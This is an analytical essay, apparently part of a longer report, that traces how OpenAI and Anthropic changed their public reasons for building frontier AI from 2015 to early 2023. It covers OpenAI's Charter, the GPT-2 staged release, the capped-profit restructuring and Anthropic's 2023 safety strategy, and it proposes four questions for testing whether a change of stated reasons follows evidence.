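# How Anthropic and OpenAI Changed Their Public Reasons for Building Frontier AI

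## What the companies claimed, and how a change of reasons can be tested

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both have given safety as a main reason they exist. OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit research company (OpenAI, 2015). Anthropic followed in 2021. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, all seven of its co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and they say they left to build a company that put safety first.

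Since then both companies have changed the reasons they give in public for building these systems. Two statements from Anthropic show how much its reasons have changed. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". In May 2026 it issued *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China whose summary opens, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

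On a narrow reading the two are compatible, since a lab that keeps its methods secret both avoids speeding up its rivals and protects its own lead. But the reasons for secrecy differ, and they imply different behavior in new situations. A company that wants AI development to go slowly should slow down when it is ahead, whereas one that believes its side must lead should slow down only as much as it can without losing that lead.

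### Frontier models, compute and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. As developers release better models, one that led the field in spring may trail it by winter, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep building new ones.

Building frontier AI takes compute, meaning the specialised chips, and the computing work done on them, that train and run AI models. In 2019 several of Anthropic's founders, then at OpenAI, worked out "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves predictably as its makers enlarge it and train it on more data. By Anthropic's account in 2023, the computation that went into the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. Costs have grown too. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) put the company's spending on computing and cloud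 capacity in 2025 at $7.33 billion, against revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, with $518 billion of spending on data centres and chips planned for the coming years. A lab that wants to be at the frontier for the sake of safety therefore needs customers and investors on a large scale, which makes it hard to separate the influence of evidence from that of money in the changes of reasons described below.

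Export controls are US rules, tightened since October 2022, that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The US government can impose them because American companies develop the most capable chips. The rules hold back American labs' Chinese competitors without restricting what the American labs can buy. Stricter controls therefore also help the business of any American lab that argues for them, whatever the policy's other merits.

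### Why a worried company would build at all

Neither company denies that its position looks odd. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and behave, describes the company's existence as "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

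That argument depends mostly on the word "regardless." If Anthropic's presence makes its rivals move faster, then Anthropic is causing part of what is coming. One reader made roughly this complaint in a comment on the 2023 essay *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, as posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. The reader said that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two ostensibly safety-minded companies, seemed to be speeding up AI progress by racing each other.

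Both companies also made a frontier-access argument, that some safety research requires advanced models. Anthropic held in 2023 that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and that some safety techniques work only on large models, so a lab with only small models could neither study those dangers nor test the remedies. OpenAI made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, crediting its best safety work to its most capable models. (OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) OpenAI gave a third argument, about influence, in its 2018 Charter, which said that it had to be "on the cutting edge" to shape AI's effect on society because advocacy alone would not be enough.

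All of these reasons rest on factual claims that could turn out to be false. The frontier-access argument is weaker if researchers can do the important safety work on smaller or older models, or on models built by other companies. The argument from influence is weaker if governments and rivals listen to a leading lab no more than to an outside critic.

The claim that democracies must lead, or democratic-lead argument, has the same structure as Anthropic's bet, with an authoritarian government in place of the careless rival. But it requires democracies to stay ahead, whereas a lab could do useful safety research from slightly behind the leaders. The remedies also differ, because American law can bind a careless American company but not a Chinese one.

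### Four questions for a change of reasons

A change of reasons is no fault in itself. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it regarded its research plans as short-term bets which it was prepared to alter as it learned more. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promised that the company would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Those are the companies' own standards, and four questions put them to work:

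1. Did new evidence come before the change?
2. Did the company cite that evidence at the time?
3. Did the new reason ever require the company to do something costly?
4. Did the company's argument weaken when the evidence for it weakened?

Testing whether the evidence came before a new reason requires the date the evidence appeared and the date the company first gave the reason. But labs know things before the public does, because they see their own unreleased models and may notice foreign users copying their models months before announcing it. A claim made before the public evidence may therefore still have a basis, though the company should later explain what it was. The evidence must also be relevant to the claim. A strong new Chinese model, for example, is evidence of how close China is, but it is little help in judging whether a race would end well.

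It matters whether a company cited a reason at the time, because explanations tend to become more convincing in hindsight. In his text, Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2 (the numbers that make up the trained model). He calls the worry misplaced and says it led to the company's policy of releasing models step by step. This account of learning from experience may well be accurate, but he wrote it in 2026 about a model from 2019. OpenAI's writing from 2019 is better evidence of its reasons at the time.

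A company's stated reason is more credible when the company gives something up to act on it. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, objected that it did not discuss anyone's incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. If Anthropic meant to resist that pressure, he thought, the claim needed much more justification. A sacrifice would provide some of that justification. OpenAI's Charter promises one: if a careful rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Altman's 2026 principles, by contrast, justify something OpenAI was already doing. He explains that the company buys huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue because it believes in "universal prosperity". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treated the principles as, among other things, a rationale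 for the company's more unconventional business moves. When a reason recommends only what a company was already doing, outsiders cannot tell from it whether the company believes it. It does not prove bad faith either, since the right policy is sometimes also the profitable one. A burden that falls on competitors, as export controls do, should not count as a sacrifice.

The last question can be tested only when the evidence moves against the company. Suppose a lab urges speed because Chinese models are only a few months behind. If the gap then widens, its case for speed should weaken, but the lab might instead argue that the country should hurry to secure its large lead. Each argument can be reasonable on its own. But if a lab uses whichever one suits the current gap, no measurement of the gap could change its conclusion, unless it has said beforehand how large a lead would be enough. ChinAI's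 *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, makes a similar charge against Anthropic's policy papers, comparing them to religious dogma and criticizing an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence. This is a strong charge, and it needs checking against what Anthropic wrote each time the evidence changed.

Of the four answers, those about timing and citation deserve less weight than the other two. A company that only wanted a convenient story could easily wait for suitable news and mention it. It would find it much harder to give something up, or to soften its case when the news no longer supported it.

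### A trial run on OpenAI's tax returns

OpenAI's mission statements are a small example of how the questions work and where they mislead. OpenAI's non-profit is a tax-exempt charity, so it has to describe its mission on a yearly return to the US tax authorities. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the wording for every year from 2016 to 2024. The first version included benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", helping the world build safe AI, and sharing plans openly. OpenAI dropped the part about sharing plans openly in 2018. In 2021 it replaced helping the world build safe AI with a goal of developing and deploying safe AI itself, and in 2022 it added the word "safely". In 2024 it cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety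 or financial return.

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the loss of "safely" with OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit business. That reading is persuasive for the clause about financial return, because deleting it removed a constraint just as the constraint was becoming awkward. However, the tax returns contain no evidence or explanation for the deletion.

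The removal of "safely" is weaker evidence. The word had been in the mission for only two years, and the sentence that remained in 2024 is almost identical to the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which also includes a commitment on long-term safety. Someone at OpenAI may simply have copied the standard wording onto the form. Outsiders cannot rule out a less innocent explanation, but the 2024 return cannot establish one.

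Anthropic's legal papers pose the opposite problem. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 incorporation documents committed it to developing advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that every later version up to 2024 uses "long term benefit" instead. The wording has been fairly consistent, but that tells us little because the phrase "long term benefit" is broad enough to cover both the reluctance of 2023 and the paper of 2026.

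Documents can also change after publication. OpenAI's founding announcement, as it now appears on the company's website, calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy posted that December by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, has "as is possible safely" at the same point. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI later edited the page. Anyone relying on the current version would miss that the founders qualified their openness from the first day, so copies made at the time are better evidence of the original wording than the companies' own archives.

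### Explanations other than evidence and money

Besides new facts and new funding, at least three other things can change what a company says.

One possible explanation for a change of reasons is a new audience. Anthropic wrote first for researchers, and later for investors and for Washington. If only the audience has changed, documents from the same months should give different reasons to different readers, and those written for the original readers should still give the old reason. Sometimes even the wording hardly changes for a new audience. In a statement submitted to US senators, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan reused the essay's account of scaling laws nearly verbatim, including the comparison with the cost of the Hubble Space Telescope.

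Anthropic gave investors a more complicated version of its reasons. The Los Angeles Times counted 80 pages on risk in the 261-page prospectus that the company circulated in September 2026. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* identified as the central paradox the claim that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. This form of the frontier-access argument also explains why the company needs capital. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, about the public filing that followed in October, thezvi concluded that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every hazard they can think of, which makes the number of pages on risk a poor guide to how a company is arguing. Comparing the reasons Anthropic gives investors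 with the reasons it gave researchers is more informative.

Texts written for Washington have to propose something that Washington can do, so OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to put forward whichever of their concerns a legislator could act on. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic's May 2026 paper asked for tighter export controls.

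A company's reasons may also have changed because the political climate did. If so, companies, officials and commentators would adopt the same language at about the same time, after an election or a new law and without a particular technical result to prompt them. The heise online article *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found Altman's principles more political in tone than the 2018 Charter. Political climate is hard to distinguish from convenience, because agreeing with the current government is usually convenient. The two can be told apart when the climate changes again and a company either keeps its argument or drops it.

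Finally, a company may add a reason without giving up its old ones. The old reasons should then keep appearing in later documents and affecting decisions. There is some evidence of this at Anthropic, whose January 2026 constitution, released four months before the paper on China, still refers readers to the 2023 essay. But a company can keep stating a reason after it has stopped affecting its decisions. A test is to find a decision on which the old and new reasons favored different choices, and see which reason the company followed.

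None of this shows motive directly. Lawyers, policy staff and executives all help shape public documents, and the people involved may have had several motives or disagreed with one another. Private remarks are not much better evidence. The commenter who worried about OpenAI and Anthropic racing each other also reported that an Anthropic employee had described a plan to stay near the front of the field, but not at the very front, to avoid intensifying a race. That account is second-hand, comes from one unnamed employee, and may reflect only that person's understanding of the company. The order of events, the evidence a company cited and what it gave up can all be checked. They can make one explanation more likely than another, but they can't reveal what anyone privately believed.

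## OpenAI's promise of restraint, and an early warning about China, 2015 to 2020

When OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015, its backers, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had committed $1 billion, and the founders planned to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. Because donors funded the work, researchers would have no obligations to shareholders. OpenAI would encourage them to publish their papers and code, would share any patents with the world, and would collaborate freely with other institutions.

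The founders said they were adding another lab to the field because they could not predict when human-level AI would arrive, and they wanted a leading research institution to exist by then that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They also wanted the technology spread as widely as was safe. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the word "safely" from the site one day after the launch, which supports the wording in Conn's copy of the announcement.

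The announcement does not mention Google, but fear of Google seems to have been an important private motive. In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that it drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, which quotes and summarizes the investigation, Altman won Musk's backing by arguing that Google should not be the one to build AI, and the founders also feared an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person with sole control of AGI would become uniquely powerful. Fortune (2023) likewise described the new lab as the intended opposite of Google and its AI lab DeepMind.

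A public-spirited research institute can do useful work from some way behind the leaders, but a counterweight to Google is useful only if it keeps up with one of the richest companies in the world. If countering Google, the private reason, was the stronger one, OpenAI was likely to need more money than its donors could give, whatever its founders expected in 2015. Altman's case against Google also has the same form as the later arguments about careless labs and China.

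The public reason also helped OpenAI recruit. According to passages that thezvi quoted, Altman promised the first recruits that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and programmers accepted considerably lower pay to join. Staff therefore made most of the sacrifice for the founding rationale, and their lower pay is better evidence of what they believed than of what their recruiters believed.

### The reported warning of 2017

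By the summer of 2017, according to The New Yorker, Altman was warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". To keep pace with it, he said, his company would need public funding in the billions. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings, and after one of them he told an official that he would follow up with evidence, but he never did.

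Published accounts of this story differ in strength. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, wrote that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, wrote that one official checked the claim and concluded that Altman had made it all up. The official's quoted words are narrower: "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Altman could have used a rumour that way while half believing it, and failing to find a secret programme does not prove that none existed. Still, Altman was asking for billions, so it was up to him to support the claim, and he offered nothing that anyone could check.

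Altman said in 2026 that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way. That disputes the wording but leaves open whether he warned the officials about some Chinese programme in other words. thezvi judged the claim false however Altman had phrased it, but added no evidence. Altman may have heard something in 2017 that was not public, but by 2026 he had had the chance to explain what it was and had discussed only the phrasing.

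Another fundraising idea from the same year makes the warning harder to take at face value. Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race, including an international body for cooperation on safety. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, reportedly responded that OpenAI could instead play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma, in which parties acting in their own interest all end up worse off. Each government would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous if the others paid. Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

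OpenAI disputes this. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reported the company's reply that the description was "ridiculous" and that at most people had casually discussed ideas for encouraging nations to cooperate. Brockman has said that he was not serious. Clark's account calls for some caution because he now works for Anthropic, a competitor, but The New Yorker says it also reviewed documents from the time. In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* cited a new report that the company had considered partnerships with China and Russia before Amodei left.

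Anyone who believed that China was already running a crash programme, and that America had to keep ahead of it, would have had little reason to invite China to bid. Altman and Brockman may have disagreed, or neither may have thought the matter through. On this evidence, the China claim and the bidding plan were both tied to a need for money, but they implied different views of China.

The claim also stayed out of OpenAI's public documents. China does not appear in the founding announcement, the 2018 Charter, or the company's 2019 statements about its new structure and its language model GPT-2. Well before OpenAI made the democratic-lead argument publicly, Altman was making an early form of it to officials who could fund the company.

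### What the Charter promised

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, after about two years of internal work on strategy. The company said it would try to build safe AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. In keeping with that definition of success, it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It made this commitment because it worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions.

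To act on the promise, OpenAI would have to conclude that the rival shared its values, took safety seriously, and was both close to AGI and closer than OpenAI was. The only measure of closeness the company gave was a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It left the other details to "case-by-case agreements", presumably with the rival.

OpenAI's Charter provides for no outside panel to judge when the time has come, and it gives the rival no right to demand help. OpenAI would therefore decide for itself whether it had to abandon its own project. It would rely on a forecast, and forecasts of AGI differ so widely that a reluctant company could find a respectable one that put success three years away.

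The condition about values narrows the promise further. If the founders distrusted Google as much as The New Yorker reports, then Google, the rival they had most reason to expect, might never have qualified. A secret Chinese programme would not have qualified either. The clause left OpenAI free to race against the competitors whose success it feared. Still, a promise to help whichever project was ahead, however reckless, would have been worse. A friendly rival was also plausible, since several of OpenAI's senior staff founded one within three years.

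The clause also did not apply to the early stages of the race. Nothing in the Charter obliged OpenAI to go slowly in 2018, and its claim that OpenAI had to be on the cutting edge was a reason to move quickly. The restraint was due at the end, when a company would have the most to lose and the most people with a stake in refusing.

Farrow and Marantz suggested that the moment had arguably arrived in June 2025, when Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started". On a strict reading, though, a statement about the whole field does not identify a rival ahead of OpenAI, so the clause could settle little even after OpenAI's own chief executive had declared the late stage under way. *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise, alongside the cap on investors' returns, as a sign that OpenAI's incentives favoured a good outcome. Altman's 2026 principles leave the promise out, as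 index.vn pointed out.

### GPT-2 and the question of what to publish

OpenAI had also written in the Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing over time. It acted on this ten months later with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets and the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, described that version. OpenAI released a much smaller one and withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

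OpenAI's reasons concerned ordinary misuse, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and spam. It did not suggest that GPT-2 itself could escape control or threaten lives. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss publication norms. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was the right one.

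The idea of a release in stages came in May, as an addition to the original post.

| 2019 | Open to everyone | Open to selected partners |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | |
| May | 345 million | 762 million and 1.5 billion |
| August | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

(The 762 million and 774 million models are the same one. OpenAI later revised its count, and likewise gave the 345 million model as 355 million.)

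OpenAI planned to see how people used the model at each stage before going further. In May it considered how easily people could write coherent text with each size of the model, how soon others would build an equivalent, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, it knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, and it had found no malicious uses of the versions already public. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI thought both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating.

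OpenAI published its findings when it released the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72, and the full model 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

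Critics had objected from the first week. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for release but declined to say that OpenAI had been wrong. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, ran essays on both sides. Its *OpenAI* urged the company to open-source the model and complained of media coverage that treated AI research as "too dangerous to release". Its *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Others accused the company of generating hype. A former OpenAI intern discussed that charge in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) and reported being shocked at how good the model's writing was. In late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue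 model for a single plausible sentence.

The critics had the stronger argument about GPT-2. Five groups could build the full model within six months, and nobody found the widespread abuse that had been feared. But OpenAI had claimed only that the risk was uncertain and that some delay was worthwhile, so the result damages its case less than it might seem to. When the evidence of harm did not appear, the company released the model, as its reasoning required. Few of the safety reasons in this history were tested so quickly, and OpenAI deserves credit for its response.

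In his 2026 principles, Altman recalled that the worry was misplaced and that it led to the policy of releasing models step by step. His account of the policy's origin fits the record, since OpenAI said in May 2019 that it hoped to use staged release for future models. That the worry was misplaced is a later judgement. In November 2019 the company still expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable, and it presented the exercise as practice for more powerful ones. OpenAI later argued for a different kind of gradual release, in which it would put out each new generation as it arrived. In 2019 it had finished the strongest model before it released the weakest, so the public could adjust while OpenAI already knew what was coming.

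### From nonprofit to capped profit

On 11 March 2019, less than a month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI (2019) announced that it had created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which would employ most of its staff. It said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, that it had decided to scale up much faster than planned, and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers. A nonprofit cannot offer donors a return or give employees shares that grow in value. OpenAI said that no existing legal structure struck the right balance, so it had designed one.

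Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their stake, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. The nonprofit's board would control the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost money as a result. OpenAI also said that its daily work would not change, and that it hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to earn a return.

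The timing supports this explanation. GPT-2, a direct scale-up of an earlier model with more than ten times the parameters and data, had just set records on several language tests, and OpenAI had predicted that more computing power would bring further gains. It cited that experience when it announced the change. The reported approach to intelligence officials also implies that Altman saw a need for billions as early as 2017, which makes it less likely that anyone invented the compute explanation in 2019 to hide a profit motive. In October 2019 Fortune reported Altman's remark that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". In a later letter to employees, which OpenAI published, he wrote that the founders could not have contemplated needing hundreds of billions of dollars of compute.

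OpenAI needed so much expensive compute because it had decided to stay among the leading AI developers. It could instead have been a smaller institute that studied other people's models. The Charter gave OpenAI's reason for not doing this, which was that advocacy without technical leadership would achieve too little. Readers who doubt that claim will not be persuaded by the cost of compute, even if OpenAI stated it accurately.

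Other objections concerned the terms. Holden Karnofsky, a board member and Amodei's brother-in-law, argued during the conversion that the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time show him voting against it, according to passages thezvi quoted, but the official record lists an abstention. OpenAI says several employees recall him abstaining, and it supplied minutes that support this. His objection is compatible with the compute argument, since a charity may need investors and still sell them too much. Whether the nonprofit did so became a larger question in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized again and left it with 26 percent of the company.

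The new structure at first seemed to strengthen the stop-and-assist promise. In the March announcement, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing. Microsoft then agreed to invest $1 billion, in a deal announced in July. Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI, had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the negotiations. The first was to preserve the stop-and-assist clause, and Altman had agreed to the list. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled to The New Yorker.

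By that account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this. The details deserve some caution because the fullest version of events comes from Amodei, who now runs a direct competitor. His arithmetic also overstates the provision's effect, since a power to block mergers would not, on the wording of the Charter, have prevented OpenAI from ending its own project or sending researchers to help a rival. But Tech Brew says Amodei understood the Charter clause as a duty to donate OpenAI's resources to the rival, and a merger was the only form of help that OpenAI had spelled out in March. If the report is accurate, the company gave an investor a veto over that form of help about three months after telling the public that the mission came before investors. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues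 left in 2020 to found Anthropic.

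## Anthropic's first case: safety research without speeding up the field, 2021 to early 2023

When Anthropic introduced itself in May 2021, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said it would focus mainly on AI safety research. He also saw many ways to make money from that research, according to VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh*. Investors put in $124 million at the start and $580 million less than a year later. Most of the second sum came from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022.

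For two years Anthropic published research but said little about its strategy, under the motto "show, don't tell". It explained its strategy at length in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. Anthropic estimated that the compute used for training had grown about 250-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and another 50-fold by 2023, and it expected a further thousandfold increase within five years. From this it concluded only that the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade was above 10 percent. It said it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the rapid one it expected.

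### Why safety research would need the largest models

Anthropic called the frontier-access argument a major reason for its existence. Its general ground was that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes in sudden and unpredictable ways. It then made four more specific claims:

1. Some of the most serious dangers may arise only in systems near human level.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a human judge can find the errors.
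3. Methods and risks change as models grow, so researchers need to watch those changes in order to predict how future models will behave.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to show it convincingly, and only work on large models is likely to provide the evidence.

In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it had to develop models itself rather than pay for API access to another company's model, because researchers have to look inside a model and retrain it.

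The unpredictability of large models can also be an argument for caution. One reader of the essay mentioned three-digit addition, at which models scored close to zero until slightly larger ones scored about 80 percent. If dangerous abilities can appear that abruptly, the reader argued, it is prudent to stop enlarging models and find out what changed between generations. Anthropic's staff answered a similar question in the discussion under *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. They said that even the abrupt changes they had seen tended to take place over roughly tenfold increases in compute, though they would not rule out faster ones. If they were right, a developer willing to wait for the results could study models of intermediate size along the way.

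The claim about methods applies to some kinds of safety research more than others. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* was written shortly before the essay by someone who was considering a job at the company and had talked to its staff. In the author's understanding, Anthropic thought it needed state-of-the-art models for Constitutional AI. It thought it could start interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, on smaller models but would have to scale that work up later.

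Even if all four claims are true, they don't fully justify what Anthropic was doing. They show that safety researchers need strong models, but a lab some way behind the leaders might have models strong enough. One commenter on the job-seeker's account asked why the company aimed to be among the "top players" instead of just saying that it wanted to work with large models. As best the job-seeker understood, philanthropy could not pay for the best current models, let alone the next ones, so Anthropic needed investors and revenue. Being a major developer would also give it more influence over policy. Anthropic gave neither reason in its essay.

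Several of the founders had already had access to large models at OpenAI, so the argument also depends on a judgement that existing companies would not put safety first. Anthropic implied this when it wrote that the research required an institution that could both work with large models and prioritise safety.

### The trade-off, and when to stop

Anthropic admitted that its strategy might do harm, and wrote that it had to make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier and slow down vital work. It called this a balancing act but did not say how much acceleration would be too much. It promised that it would soon make commitments outsiders could check: to develop models beyond a certain level of ability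 only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate the models.

Anthropic's plans depended on how difficult safety turned out to be, and it described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts of power between countries. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic would find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems." Anthropic would then gather evidence that the safety techniques fail and alert the world's institutions. If the situation were nearly that bad, it suggested, the answer might be to concentrate on safety research while "halting AI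 progress in the meantime".

Anthropic published conditions under which nobody should build its product. It also wrote that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. In March 2023 it had no such evidence. A staff member said in the forum discussion that views inside the company averaged out to roughly equal odds for each scenario, and that there was "no real empirical evidence" yet to change them. He added that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying", and that no one should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario.

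The company could keep building because it did not think current systems were dangerous enough for the rule to apply. As in OpenAI's Charter, restraint would come later. But Anthropic had also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed, so the evidence that it should stop could come very late or not at all. Its staff replied that their first goal was to recognise a pessimistic scenario if they were in one. They called interpretability a high-risk bet on doing so, and acknowledged that more of their research addressed optimistic scenarios, where progress was easier.

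The reader who had raised the addition example thought that equal odds left Anthropic too much freedom, because the company could answer any objection to enlarging models by pointing to another scenario in which doing so was right. The criticism is fair, since the essay did not describe any result that would make Anthropic halt. *What could be more topical on the EAF* later made a related point, urging employees to ask whether their leaders would keep commitments to them if doing so meant falling behind in the race.

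### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic meanwhile limited what it published and what it released. It withheld most of its work on making models more capable but published its safety work, including new methods for training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Those methods can also be commercially valuable, as Anthropic acknowledged, since a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product.

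One reader asked whether the line was in the right place, given that much of Claude's usefulness came from such training. A staff member answered that Anthropic did not treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish, but weighed each release separately and formally reviewed difficult cases. Outsiders could not see those reviews, and secrecy also protected Anthropic's lead, so this limit on publishing is weak evidence of its motives.

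Holding back Claude is much better evidence of restraint, because Anthropic gave up something of value for its stated reason, which neither company had often done. Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, to enormous public interest. Anthropic began a limited deployment of Claude around the turn of the year and released it more widely in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. In the forum discussion, one reader credited the company for not going first, when an earlier release could probably have brought it a lot of investment and attention.

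The restraint had limits. Anthropic had said only that the gap was smaller, and another reader took this to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead when the company began deploying it. The rule also left Anthropic free to release a stronger model each time a rival did, however dangerous the whole field had become. One reader guessed, with about 30 percent confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. There is no public evidence for this, but if rivals can learn from an unreleased model that something is possible, the model can help speed up the field before its release.

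Anthropic's account of why it stopped waiting is also hard to check. In *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked why the company would release a model publicly if doing so would intensify a race, and wanted it to say so if the reason was to fund research. Another doubted that Anthropic needed the money. A third recalled that the limited deployment had begun roughly two months after FTX, the company's biggest funder, went bankrupt and a month before Google's investment. FTX had already paid for its shares, but VentureBeat noted questions about whether a bankruptcy court could recover the money. Since FTX failed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, the dates fit both a need for money and Anthropic's own explanation, which it published only after the deployment had begun.

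Holding back the product was consistent with the argument that safety research needs access to frontier models. For most of 2022 Anthropic had a strong model to study and no public product, so the research did not require a release, at least while investors were paying. Anthropic did give one reason for going further, that a safety-minded organisation needs experience of putting research into real systems quickly. A dispute arose in 2024 over whether it had also promised not to push the frontier.

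### No mention of China

Anthropic did not mention China, democracy or authoritarian governments in the essay. It came closest when it warned that competitive races could lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy systems, and when it listed shifts in international power among the risks of an optimistic scenario. Both times it treated rivalry between countries as a danger and did not say which country ought to win.

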